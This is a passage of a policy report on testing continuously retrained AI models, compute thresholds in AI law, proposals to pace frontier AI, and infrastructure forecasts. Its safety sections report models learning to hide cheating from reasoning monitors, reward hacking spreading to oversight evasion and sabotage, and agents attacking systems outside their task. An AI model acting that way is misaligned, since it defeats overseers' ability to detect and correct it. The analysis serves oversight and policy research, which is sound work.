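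Suppose the original model took 10²⁶ operations to train, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁵. Each update trains the model on 5 billion tokens, and the model uses 50 billion weights for each token. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so one update takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. Even if regulators added all the updates together, the company would reach the limit only after about 22,000 updates, or nearly 13 years at one every five hours.

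The rule works better for a large, one-time change. The long additional training that turned Kimi 2.5 into Composer 2 may well have used close to a third as much computation as the original training. The live updates that followed would have used very little, but they are the part that could change the model's behavior without anyone outside the company noticing.

The guidelines treat everything the original developer does after the main pretraining run as work on the same model. The developer's duties therefore still apply when it calls a new version an update, but no number of updates creates a new model for which those duties start over. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice fills part of this gap. Companies that sign it agree to update the risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and to reassess a model before releasing a change that undermines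 the earlier report.

### How small losses add up

A developer that compares each update only with the previous version can miss a slow decline. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the dangerous requests in a test, and the developer rejects any update that loses more than 0.1 points. Every update loses exactly that much:

| Update | Score | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the first version |
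|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 94.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 94.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 93.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 85.0 | 0.1 | 10.0 |

All 100 updates pass, but over three weeks the share of dangerous requests that the model answers rises from 5% to 15%. If the developer also compared every version with the first and allowed a total increase of 1 percentage point, it would stop at update 11, after a little over two days.

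A fixed baseline also makes the loss easier to measure. To detect a drop from 95% to 94.9% reliably, a developer would need about 745,000 test requests for each version. A drop from 95% to 94% takes about 8,000, and a drop to 85% only about 140. In practice, a developer can't reliably detect a 0.1-point loss when it happens, regardless of the rule.

The example assumes every change goes in the same direction. If each update instead moved the score up or down by 0.1 points at random, the score would typically end up about 1 point from where it started after 100 updates. Steady losses are more likely when something pushes the model the same way every time, as a flawed reward does. Composer's growing tendency to ask needless questions was this kind of change, and Cursor noticed it by watching the trend.

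The baseline has to stay fixed for this to work. If the developer replaces it after every full test and allows another 1-point loss each time, the model can still lose 10 points, only more slowly. Setting a minimum score for every version would prevent that. The developer also has to replace the test questions now and then, because if the same questions are used to choose among hundreds of versions, the chosen versions will increasingly be ones that happen to do well on those questions.

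The same problem can affect written arguments for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons to think its models have no severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful goals or tendencies that tests have failed to reveal. One is the company's experience with earlier models, which is reasonable evidence about the next model but much weaker evidence about the hundredth small update after it. The report lists possible sudden changes in ability or behavior among its limitations.

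### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Google found a clear case of routine training making a model harder to supervise. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, often with the help of another model, to catch cheating. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon:

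| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was cheating much less. If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to actual cheating, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2). In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and wasn't used in any released model, and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the incident to explain why Google doesn't penalize what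 a model writes in its reasoning.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes several such accidents ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). Redwood warns that the effect could spread, because developers sometimes use one model's reasoning to start training the next. It adds that Anthropic's risk reports don't rely much on reading the reasoning, so the accidents weakened Anthropic's safety case less than they would have weakened one that did.

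A penalty like this can appear to work at first. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a second model caught cheating far better when it read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and answers. When they made the second model's verdict part of the reward, a little training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with more training the agents learned to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning. A developer who tested only the first few updates would have seen the improvement and missed the later cheating.

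Cheating can also spread from one kind of task to another. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after a model learned to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, its rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. When the training tasks had no oversight, the rate of successful cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the effect may be weaker in real work.

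Researchers agree less about whether cheating leads to broader misbehavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on the company's real coding tasks also became more willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Black and colleagues (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but showed broader misbehavior only in some tests. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes another case in which cheating didn't lead to severe misbehavior. A developer should therefore expect a model that cheats on one task to cheat on similar ones, and should test for sabotage without assuming it will appear.

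Black and colleagues also found that penalizing a model for drifting from its original behavior, a common precaution, can backfire. With this penalty, their model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty probably kept the reasoning close to what the original model would have written, even though the solutions had changed.

### What each safeguard would catch

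Developers and researchers have proposed several ways to supervise a model between full tests:

| Safeguard | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests on every update | Sudden, common faults | Rare faults and anything the tests don't cover |
| Full tests at intervals | New dangerous abilities, slow drift | Faults that come and go between tests |
| A limit on total change | Slow drift on the tasks measured | Small changes that matter only in rare situations |
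| Staged release and rollback | Faults that users run into often | Rare faults, and harm nobody can undo |
| Monitoring in use | Problems nobody thought to test for | Behavior that looks harmless |
| Evaluators inside the company | Mistakes in the training process | Whatever the company doesn't show them |

Quick tests are improving because AI can now do much of the testing. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could break through its filters for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of people who had tried for rewards. It reached that goal in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A developer can run such a system far more often than a public contest. Filters outside the model also help because they stay the same when the model's weights change.

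Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a test wrongly rejects a good version 5% of the time, it will reject about seven of the 134 versions in four weeks. Engineers who see a false alarm every four days may start to ignore alarms, or rerun the test until the version passes.

Of the methods listed, only full tests at intervals can properly measure dangerous abilities, but they are slow. If a developer freezes a checkpoint every four weeks and tests it for four weeks, a fault that appears just after one checkpoint can take up to eight weeks to show up in the results, and the developer will have released almost 270 more versions by then.

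In theory, a developer could cover that gap by limiting total change, using the formula from Luo and colleagues to calculate how much drift to allow. But the permitted drift per token shrinks as answers get longer. For an agent that writes 100,000 tokens, it is a thousandth of the amount permitted for a 100-token answer. Such a limit would stop nearly all training. It also applies to averages, so a model could stay within it and still behave very differently on one request in a million.

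Staged release means giving a new version to a few users first. Suppose a product gets a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to a new version, which has a fault that appears once in 100,000 requests. In five hours the new version handles about 2,100 requests, so the fault has about a 2% chance of appearing at least once. For a 95% chance, the company would have to wait 30 days. Google's Argon model spent 13 days with selected users, which is long enough to find common problems but not necessarily rare ones.

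Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, works well after a sudden fault. After a slow decline, the developer first has to work out which version was still good. It also has to remove the faulty version's output from the training data, or the next update may reintroduce the fault.

A company can also stop releasing models for a while. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause gives testers time and keeps new abilities away from most potential attackers. It does less to reduce the risk from models that a company uses internally, which could influence how their successors are trained.

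For internal use, Anthropic relies partly on monitoring. Its August risk report describes automated reviews of its models' past actions inside the company and measures that block some actions before they happen. Monitoring has a big advantage over testing, because a model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test. But many monitors read the model's reasoning, and Google's accident shows that training can make that reasoning less informative. So the developer should also check actions and results directly, even though OpenAI found that this catches less than reading the reasoning.

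Evaluators working inside an AI company could inspect the training process. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. An evaluator who can read the training code might notice that a grader can see the model's reasoning, which nobody could discover by questioning the finished model. Inspecting the training process suits a constantly changing model because the process changes less often than the weights. However, a few evaluators can't read everything in a large company, and a company that invites them voluntarily can also restrict what they see or publish.

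The best way to safety-test a model that is updated every few hours is probably to run quick tests on every version against a fixed baseline, run full tests every month or two, monitor the model throughout, and have evaluators check any change to the rewards or the data pipeline. This would catch most faults that are common or build up slowly. A rare fault that appears suddenly would probably reach users, so the model shouldn't have abilities that could do great damage in a single use unless safeguards outside the model can contain them.

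### Do fast updates also mean fast repairs?

Frequent updates also have a safety benefit, because a developer can correct faults sooner. If users discover a problem one day after a release, it would remain for another 34 days on a five-week schedule, while a company that updates every five hours might remove it the next day.

Faster updates help less than this comparison implies, because a company with a slow schedule can also return to an earlier version, adjust a filter or release an unscheduled fix. Much of the delay may come from noticing the problem. If that takes 60 days, faster updates shorten users' exposure from at most 95 days to about 60.

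A quick repair can also hide a fault instead of removing it. The penalty in Google's training run was meant to discourage shortcuts, and it appeared to work by the most obvious measure. Google learned that it hadn't worked by also checking the solutions themselves for signs of cheating. For each fault they repair through live training, developers need at least one such measure that is not used in the reward.

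## Can governments still oversee AI through computing power?

Governments can still use computing power to tell which companies can build the largest AI models, but it is becoming a poor guide to what any particular model can do. Several laws depend on a fixed number of training operations, and that number will be less useful in 2029 than in 2026.

### Why lawmakers chose it

Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it, so it is hard to write a law that applies in advance to models with dangerous abilities. But developers can calculate how much computation training will take before they start. At six operations per weight per token, training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

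Chips are easier to control than software or ideas. Anyone can copy a program in seconds, but a large training run needs thousands of expensive machines, and only a few companies can make the parts.

### The thresholds in the EU, California and New York

| Law | Compute threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
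| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; companies with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU threshold creates a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold that does. The California and New York thresholds allow neither exception.

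No federal law sets a computing threshold. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump later signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but an order can't repeal them. California is still working out how to apply its law. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI policy around the world.

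### Too many models above the line, too many abilities below it

At $3 per chip-hour and 40% of an H100's rated speed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $10 million and 10²⁶ about $105 million. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, both costs will fall by about two thirds by the end of 2029. Many companies far from the frontier will then be able to train models above the thresholds.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as warning that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is right about the number, but lawmakers can exempt small companies by adding a second condition, as California did with its revenue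 limit for the heaviest duties.

The opposite problem, that capable models can fall below the threshold, is harder to fix. Epoch AI points out that better software lets developers reach the same ability with less training computation. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations in December 2026 would drop below the EU's threshold in early 2029 and need only about 4 × 10²⁴ by the end of that year.

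Raising the threshold would spare more startups but miss more of these cheaper models. The threshold should rise with the largest training runs if the main worry is an ability that nobody has seen before. But if the main worry is help with making a biological weapon, it should not rise, because a model that gives such help is just as dangerous when it becomes cheap to train.

RL and longer thinking further weaken the link between computation and ability. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, reports that the best score on Epoch's index of model capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A threshold can include the computation used for RL, but not the computation used for the extra thinking that customers pay for after release.

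Training across several sites makes unreported runs harder to spot, but it doesn't weaken the thresholds themselves, which count operations wherever they take place.

### How a model can cross the line after release

Suppose a company releases a model trained with 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold. Every five weeks it releases a new version after another round of RL that takes 10²⁵ operations:

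| Version | Operations added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First release | – | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Week 5 | 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Week 10 | 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Week 15 | 10²⁵ | 10.5 × 10²⁵ |

The model passes the threshold at the third update. Adding a small live update every five hours, at 1.5 × 10²¹ operations each, would increase the total by less than 1%.

California's law counts all these updates, because its definition includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The version released in week 15 would need a public report, but the first three versions wouldn't. The definition also appears to count the original training even when another company did it, so a developer that builds on a large open model could start near or above the threshold.

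The EU's position is less clear for a model that starts below 10²⁵ operations. One of the AI Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret the law, counts computation used to improve a model "prior to deployment". Read literally, that excludes training after release. But the Commission's guidelines treat the original developer's later work as part of the same model, so regulators could reasonably count that training too.

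How a company counts RL computation can also change when a model crosses a threshold. Generating attempts takes about a third as much computation as training on them. If the company counted only the training, each RL round would add 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the model would still be just under California's threshold in week 15. California's wording seems broad enough to include both generation and training. Live training is more ambiguous, because the same computation answers a customer and produces training data.

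### Few suppliers, few owners

Besides setting thresholds for computing power, governments can influence who gets chips. That influence is still strong because three companies make nearly all the HBM and only ASML makes EUV machines. A new supplier would need years to catch up with any of them.

Ownership is concentrated too. The five main hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its data doesn't cover every owner, so the true share may differ somewhat. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their hardware from these companies, a regulator could learn a lot about the leading developers from a few cloud providers.

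This concentration helps governments oversee the largest training runs much more than those near the legal thresholds. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 15,000 H100-equivalents working at 40% of their rated speed for 100 days. The 29% of computing power outside the five hyperscalers was enough for nearly 400 such runs at once. A run that filled a site the size of Meta's planned Hyperion would have needed more than half of the computing power outside those five companies.

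Several governments also share control over the chip supply. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and two of the three memory makers are South Korean, so the United States must secure their governments' cooperation or pressure them. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three US bills on export controls and chip security.

### What can an inspector find out?

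A chip could report its approximate location by answering a signed message from a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometers away. This could reveal that someone had moved a chip to another continent, but not what the chip was computing. The method works only with chips that have this feature, and someone has to follow up when a chip stops answering.

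Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many and for how long, so they can calculate the most computation a customer could have done. At full rated speed, 10,000 H100s can do about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so a customer who rented that many for a month can't have passed 10²⁶. A customer with 100,000 chips could have passed it, but might have used them to answer users' questions instead of training a model. If a company rented 10,000 chips from each of three providers, no single provider could tell that the combined total could pass 10²⁶. Governments would have to collect the reports in one place and identify customers who use several company names.

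Pretraining is recognizable because thousands of chips exchange data at regular intervals and stay busy day and night, while the load on chatbot servers follows users' waking hours. Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to recognize because the chips that generate the model's attempts at tasks do the same work as chips serving customers. A provider might notice new weights arriving from another cluster every few minutes, but companies that frequently update their models also send new weights to ordinary servers. In live training, customers' requests produce the training data, so training and serving customers can't be fully separated even in principle.

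Export controls limit how many chips a country can buy, but they provide no way to verify how the chips are used. The controls have held Huawei back but haven't stopped smuggling. A ban on selling a chip also doesn't prevent people from using it over the internet unless it covers rental.

None of these methods can show how a developer trained a particular model, so someone has to look inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Evaluators could check how a company counts its training operations, but only in companies and countries that let them in.

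### From an open letter to a speed limit

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the effort and said it expected that the world might need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

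By September, Amodei thought that point had come. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. His November plan calls for a law with five parts:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
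- Evaluators work inside every frontier company.
- A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve future models.
- The government can block training or release when a model reaches certain levels of ability without matching safeguards.

Amodei opposes a general pause because he believes that companies can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own models, starting when training ends.

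In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is modest because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project got similar results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. The two analyses share a model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right, and Lifland stresses that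 the uncertainty is large. But the delays in both analyses are much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period absurdly short and wants companies to stop. Lifland also wants to pause AI research and then try to negotiate an international agreement, but he supports the waiting period as a first step. Lifland's criticism is more useful because a short trial can show whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research at all.

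### Is this regulatory capture?

Axios reported in December that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The charge is plausible because embedded evaluators and mandatory tests would cost large companies a much smaller share of their revenue than small ones.

Other parts of the plan don't fit well with the idea that Anthropic wants rules that suit itself. A company with that aim would normally ask for one federal law to replace stricter state laws, and for protection from lawsuits. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants states to be free to go further and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A power to block training would also affect Anthropic before most startups.

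Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Sacks answered Amodei's September essay by telling the leading companies to go ahead and slow down without asking permission. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, likewise said that safety was the companies' responsibility. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and an agreement among rivals may break competition law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination need government support for legal reasons.

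### California's proposed speed limits

On December 8, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a California bill with two ways to slow AI research from April 2027. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but also describe its weaknesses. They have advised one of its sponsors.

The bill would limit the share of its computing power that a very large developer can use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. It would also make the developer wait before using a new model for such research. It doesn't yet specify the share or the length of the wait. The limits would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, which answers Sacks's objection about startups.

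Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues expect a newly trained model below that threshold to be better than an older, larger model that has completed a waiting period of several months. A company could then use the smaller model for its research and hardly slow down. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

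Verification is another weak point. Companies could choose their own method of measuring computation, and the bill wouldn't require independent checks of their reports until October 2028, 18 months after the limits began. A large developer could also let a startup use its newest model for research and later benefit from the results.

### Would perplexity be a better measure?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that doesn't depend on counting operations. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that companies should compare their models by how well they predict text. If a model gave every correct next token a probability of 50%, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would be about 0.69 in this example. A lower loss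 means better predictions.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behavior better.

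On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported common limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models in September. Unlike Amodei, they didn't say who would enforce the limits.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute threshold. If a company learns to train an equally good base model with a tenth of the computation, the total operations used in training fall, but the model's perplexity doesn't change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

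Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected that the measure ignores RL. In his best example, given in the Rupture Brief, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan also warned that companies under such a limit would put more effort into RL, which might be more dangerous.

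Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability still rose 52% as fast as that of the best open models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of leading closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be even smaller, because companies would move people and chips from pretraining to RL.

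Companies can't compare their scores directly either. Each uses its own private code, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models compress a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, even though both have a loss of 0.20 per character.

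That part is easy to correct, but the companies' models would also have to be tested on the same text. If the companies knew the text, it could end up in their training data, so an independent organization would have to keep it secret and run the test itself.

### What about a model that never stops training?

Most of these proposals assume that training ends and a finished model begins its working life. A model that its developer updates every five hours would fare very differently under each:

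| Proposal | Effect on a model updated every five hours |
|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | None, as long as the base model stays the same |
| Amodei's waiting period | Depends on which earlier version the company compares it with |
| SB 27's waiting period | Starts again after every update |
| Power to block models at set levels of ability | Applies only when someone tests the current version |
| SB 27's limit on research computing | Counts the training, however many versions it produces |

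The perplexity limit is the weakest here because live training happens after the stage it measures. Pachocki allows for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and overseeing a continuously trained model would require them.

Amodei's waiting period applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". As with the retesting rules, it would not cover small updates unless the company had to compare each one with a fixed earlier version, such as the last one to complete the wait. A law would also have to define when training ends, because Anthropic's 14 days start only then.

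SB 27 avoids that difficulty by counting the wait from the last change to the weights. A live model's weights keep changing, so it would never be old enough to use for research, and the company would have to freeze a copy. With a 60-day wait, that copy would be 288 updates behind the live version by the time researchers could use it. The company could still train the live model and serve it to customers. But the bill also restricts using a new model's output to improve training, and Lifland and colleagues find its definition of the wait somewhat vague. That wording would need to be interpreted as soon as a company had a model that learns from its own answers.

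The limit on research computing suits continuous training best because it doesn't depend on when one model ends and the next begins. But if a customer's request also produces training data, the company can record the computation as service and leave it out of its research total. Suppose the limit is 40%, and a company spends 35% of its computing power on declared research and 20% on requests that it also trains on. Its research share is either 35% or 55%, depending on how it classifies those requests, and only someone with access to its records could tell which figure is right.

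## How good have forecasts of AI infrastructure been?

Forecasts of AI infrastructure have been fairly good a year ahead and much worse beyond that. Most large errors so far have been underestimates. Forecasters were more accurate about how many chips factories would produce than about how much customers would pay for them.

The table includes forecasts from Omdia, a market research firm, and Nvidia, which forecasts its own sales every quarter. The AI Futures Project published Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* in April 2025 to support *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast AI progress. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, also from April 2025, extrapolated the past growth of the largest AI systems to 2030. Epoch AI measured how fast prices were falling, and the IEA projects electricity use.

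| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2024 | Omdia | AI chip market of $151 billion in 2029 | About $200 billion in 2025 | Passed four years early |
| August 2025 | Omdia | $207 billion in 2025 | About $200 billion | Small |
| August 2025 | Omdia | $286 billion in 2030 | Nvidia alone on course for about $305 billion in the year to January 2027 | Passed about four years early |
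| April 2025 | Dean | 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | About 20 million | 10% too low |
| April 2025 | Dean | 40 million at the end of 2026 | About 53 million if the recent trend holds | 25% too low |
| April 2025 | Dean | 15 GW of AI data centers at the end of 2025 | About 30 GW | 50% too low |
| April 2025 | AI Futures Project | 435 GW by 2030 | Not yet known | Since cut to 300 GW |
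| April 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Power of the largest system doubles yearly, so about 750 MW by July 2026 | 946 MW for computing equipment alone | At least 20% too low |
| April 2026 | IEA | Data centers use 950 TWh in 2030 | Not yet known | Since raised to 1,000 TWh |
| Early 2025 | Epoch AI | Price of matching GPT-4 on science questions falling 40-fold a year (a trend, not a forecast) | About 13-fold a year across five benchmarks | Three times too fast |
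| May 2026 | Nvidia | Revenue of $91 billion next quarter | $96.2 billion | 5% too low |
| August 2026 | Nvidia | Revenue of $108 billion next quarter | $115.8 billion | 7% too low |

Some of the outcomes are estimates too, and Dean's 10% error for 2025 is well within the uncertainty of Epoch AI's chip count.

### A 2030 market that arrived in 2026

Omdia's August 2025 forecast implied that the AI chip market would grow by less than 7% a year after 2025. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's data center revenue was 110% higher than a year earlier.

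That revenue includes networking equipment, which Omdia doesn't count. According to Public TV, computing products brought in $60.4 billion of Nvidia's $75.2 billion in data center revenue in the first quarter of its fiscal year, or 80%. If that share held and the fourth quarter only equals the third, Nvidia's computing revenue for the year will be about $305 billion. Some of that may come from equipment that Omdia wouldn't count as chips, but Omdia's total also includes chips from Google, AMD, Huawei and every other company.

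Omdia's forecast for 2025 itself was about right. Nvidia's data center revenue was $193.7 billion in the year to January 2026 (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026*, 2026). Computing made up 84% of that revenue in the first three quarters, according to Epoch AI, which suggests about $164 billion for the full year. Subtracting this from Omdia's forecast leaves $43 billion for all the other chip makers, which is plausible.

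Omdia had made a similar mistake before. Its previous forecast, reported in UKTIN's *Omdia*, was that growth would slow sharply from 2026. Omdia's analyst Alexander Harrowell argued that the biggest models had stopped growing and that models of a given size were becoming more efficient. In 2025 he again expected efficiency to slow demand, though he also named reasoning models as a reason for growth. Efficiency did improve, but customers used the cheaper tokens for much longer jobs. Cyprus Mail reported that by August 2026 Omdia had sharply raised its forecast for the whole semiconductor industry and expected revenue to grow 94.1% that year, mainly because of memory.

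Even the buyers underestimated their own spending. In April, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined 2026 capital spending plans by roughly $100 billion, to about $725 billion, according to Dataconomy (2026). In July, the research firm IDC (2026) also raised its 2026 forecast for AI infrastructure.

All these results come from a boom, which makes every cautious forecast look too low, so they don't show that the highest forecast is always the best. If AI revenue had stalled in 2025, Omdia's forecast might now look accurate.

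### The right number of chips, half the power

Dean's forecast for 2025 was nearly right about chips but predicted only half the actual power. He assumed that each H100 needs 1,000 watts of data center capacity, but Epoch AI's figure of 690,000 H100s per gigawatt of computing equipment implies about 1,450 watts each, not counting cooling.

The 30-gigawatt outcome may overstate the error in Dean's forecast. Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying the rated power of all chips sold by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, as if every chip were running at full power. Probably only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation, which would reduce the figure to 18 to 24 gigawatts, still above Dean's forecast of 15.

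He was right about what would limit production. He expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to be the bottlenecks through 2027, and considered a shortage of processor wafers very unlikely. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on the largest training runs, followed by chip manufacturing. So far, shortages of chip parts have limited the world's total AI computing capacity more than power has. But Epoch AI's forecast was about single training runs up to 2030, so it may still prove right.

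The AI Futures Project later cut its forecast for the end of 2030 from 435 to 300 gigawatts. This is a larger cut than it looks, because the world had 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and the group had expected 15. The original forecast required growth of 1.96-fold a year, while the new one requires only 1.58-fold.

Europe 2031 attributes the slower growth mainly to the limited supply of EUV machines. Dean had anticipated such a limit, and expected annual growth in chip production to fall after 2027 from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold. If yearly additions of power had grown at that slower rate, his 62 gigawatts at the end of 2027 would have risen to only about 220 by the end of 2030. The group therefore seems to have reached its 435-gigawatt figure by extending a smooth trend without accounting for a physical limit it already knew about.

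The IEA may have made the opposite mistake. Its April analysis places the main upside after 2030, and even its raised projection implies growth of only about 16% a year until then, which looks too low given the number of chips on order.

### Announcements and roadmaps

A list of announced data centers is a poor forecast of what will exist, as the dispute over late American projects showed. Europe 2031 nevertheless assumes that developers will build most of the projects announced in Europe. An earlier draft put European AI capacity at 2.3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and just over 17 in 2031. The final version lowered the 2026 figure, which covers the capacity closest to being built, to around 2 gigawatts, and raised the 2031 figure, which consists mostly of plans, to almost 21. Europe 2031 acknowledges that some projects may fail, but notes that its list also leaves out projects that haven't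 been announced yet.

Chip roadmaps are unreliable too. Dean's forecast included an Nvidia GPU with a terabyte of memory for 2027 or 2028, but Nvidia is now reportedly considering much less for Rubin Ultra. Rubin CPX disappeared from Nvidia's plans within months of its announcement. Such changes have little effect on forecasts of total chip production, because the factories can make a different design. They matter far more when forecasting how many users or agents the chips can serve, which depends heavily on memory.

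### How a small error grows

An error in the starting level stays the same in percentage terms, but an error in the yearly growth rate compounds. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centers at the start of 2026, so growth of 2.2-fold would bring it to 66 by the end of the year. From there, two forecasters who expect different growth rates move apart quickly:

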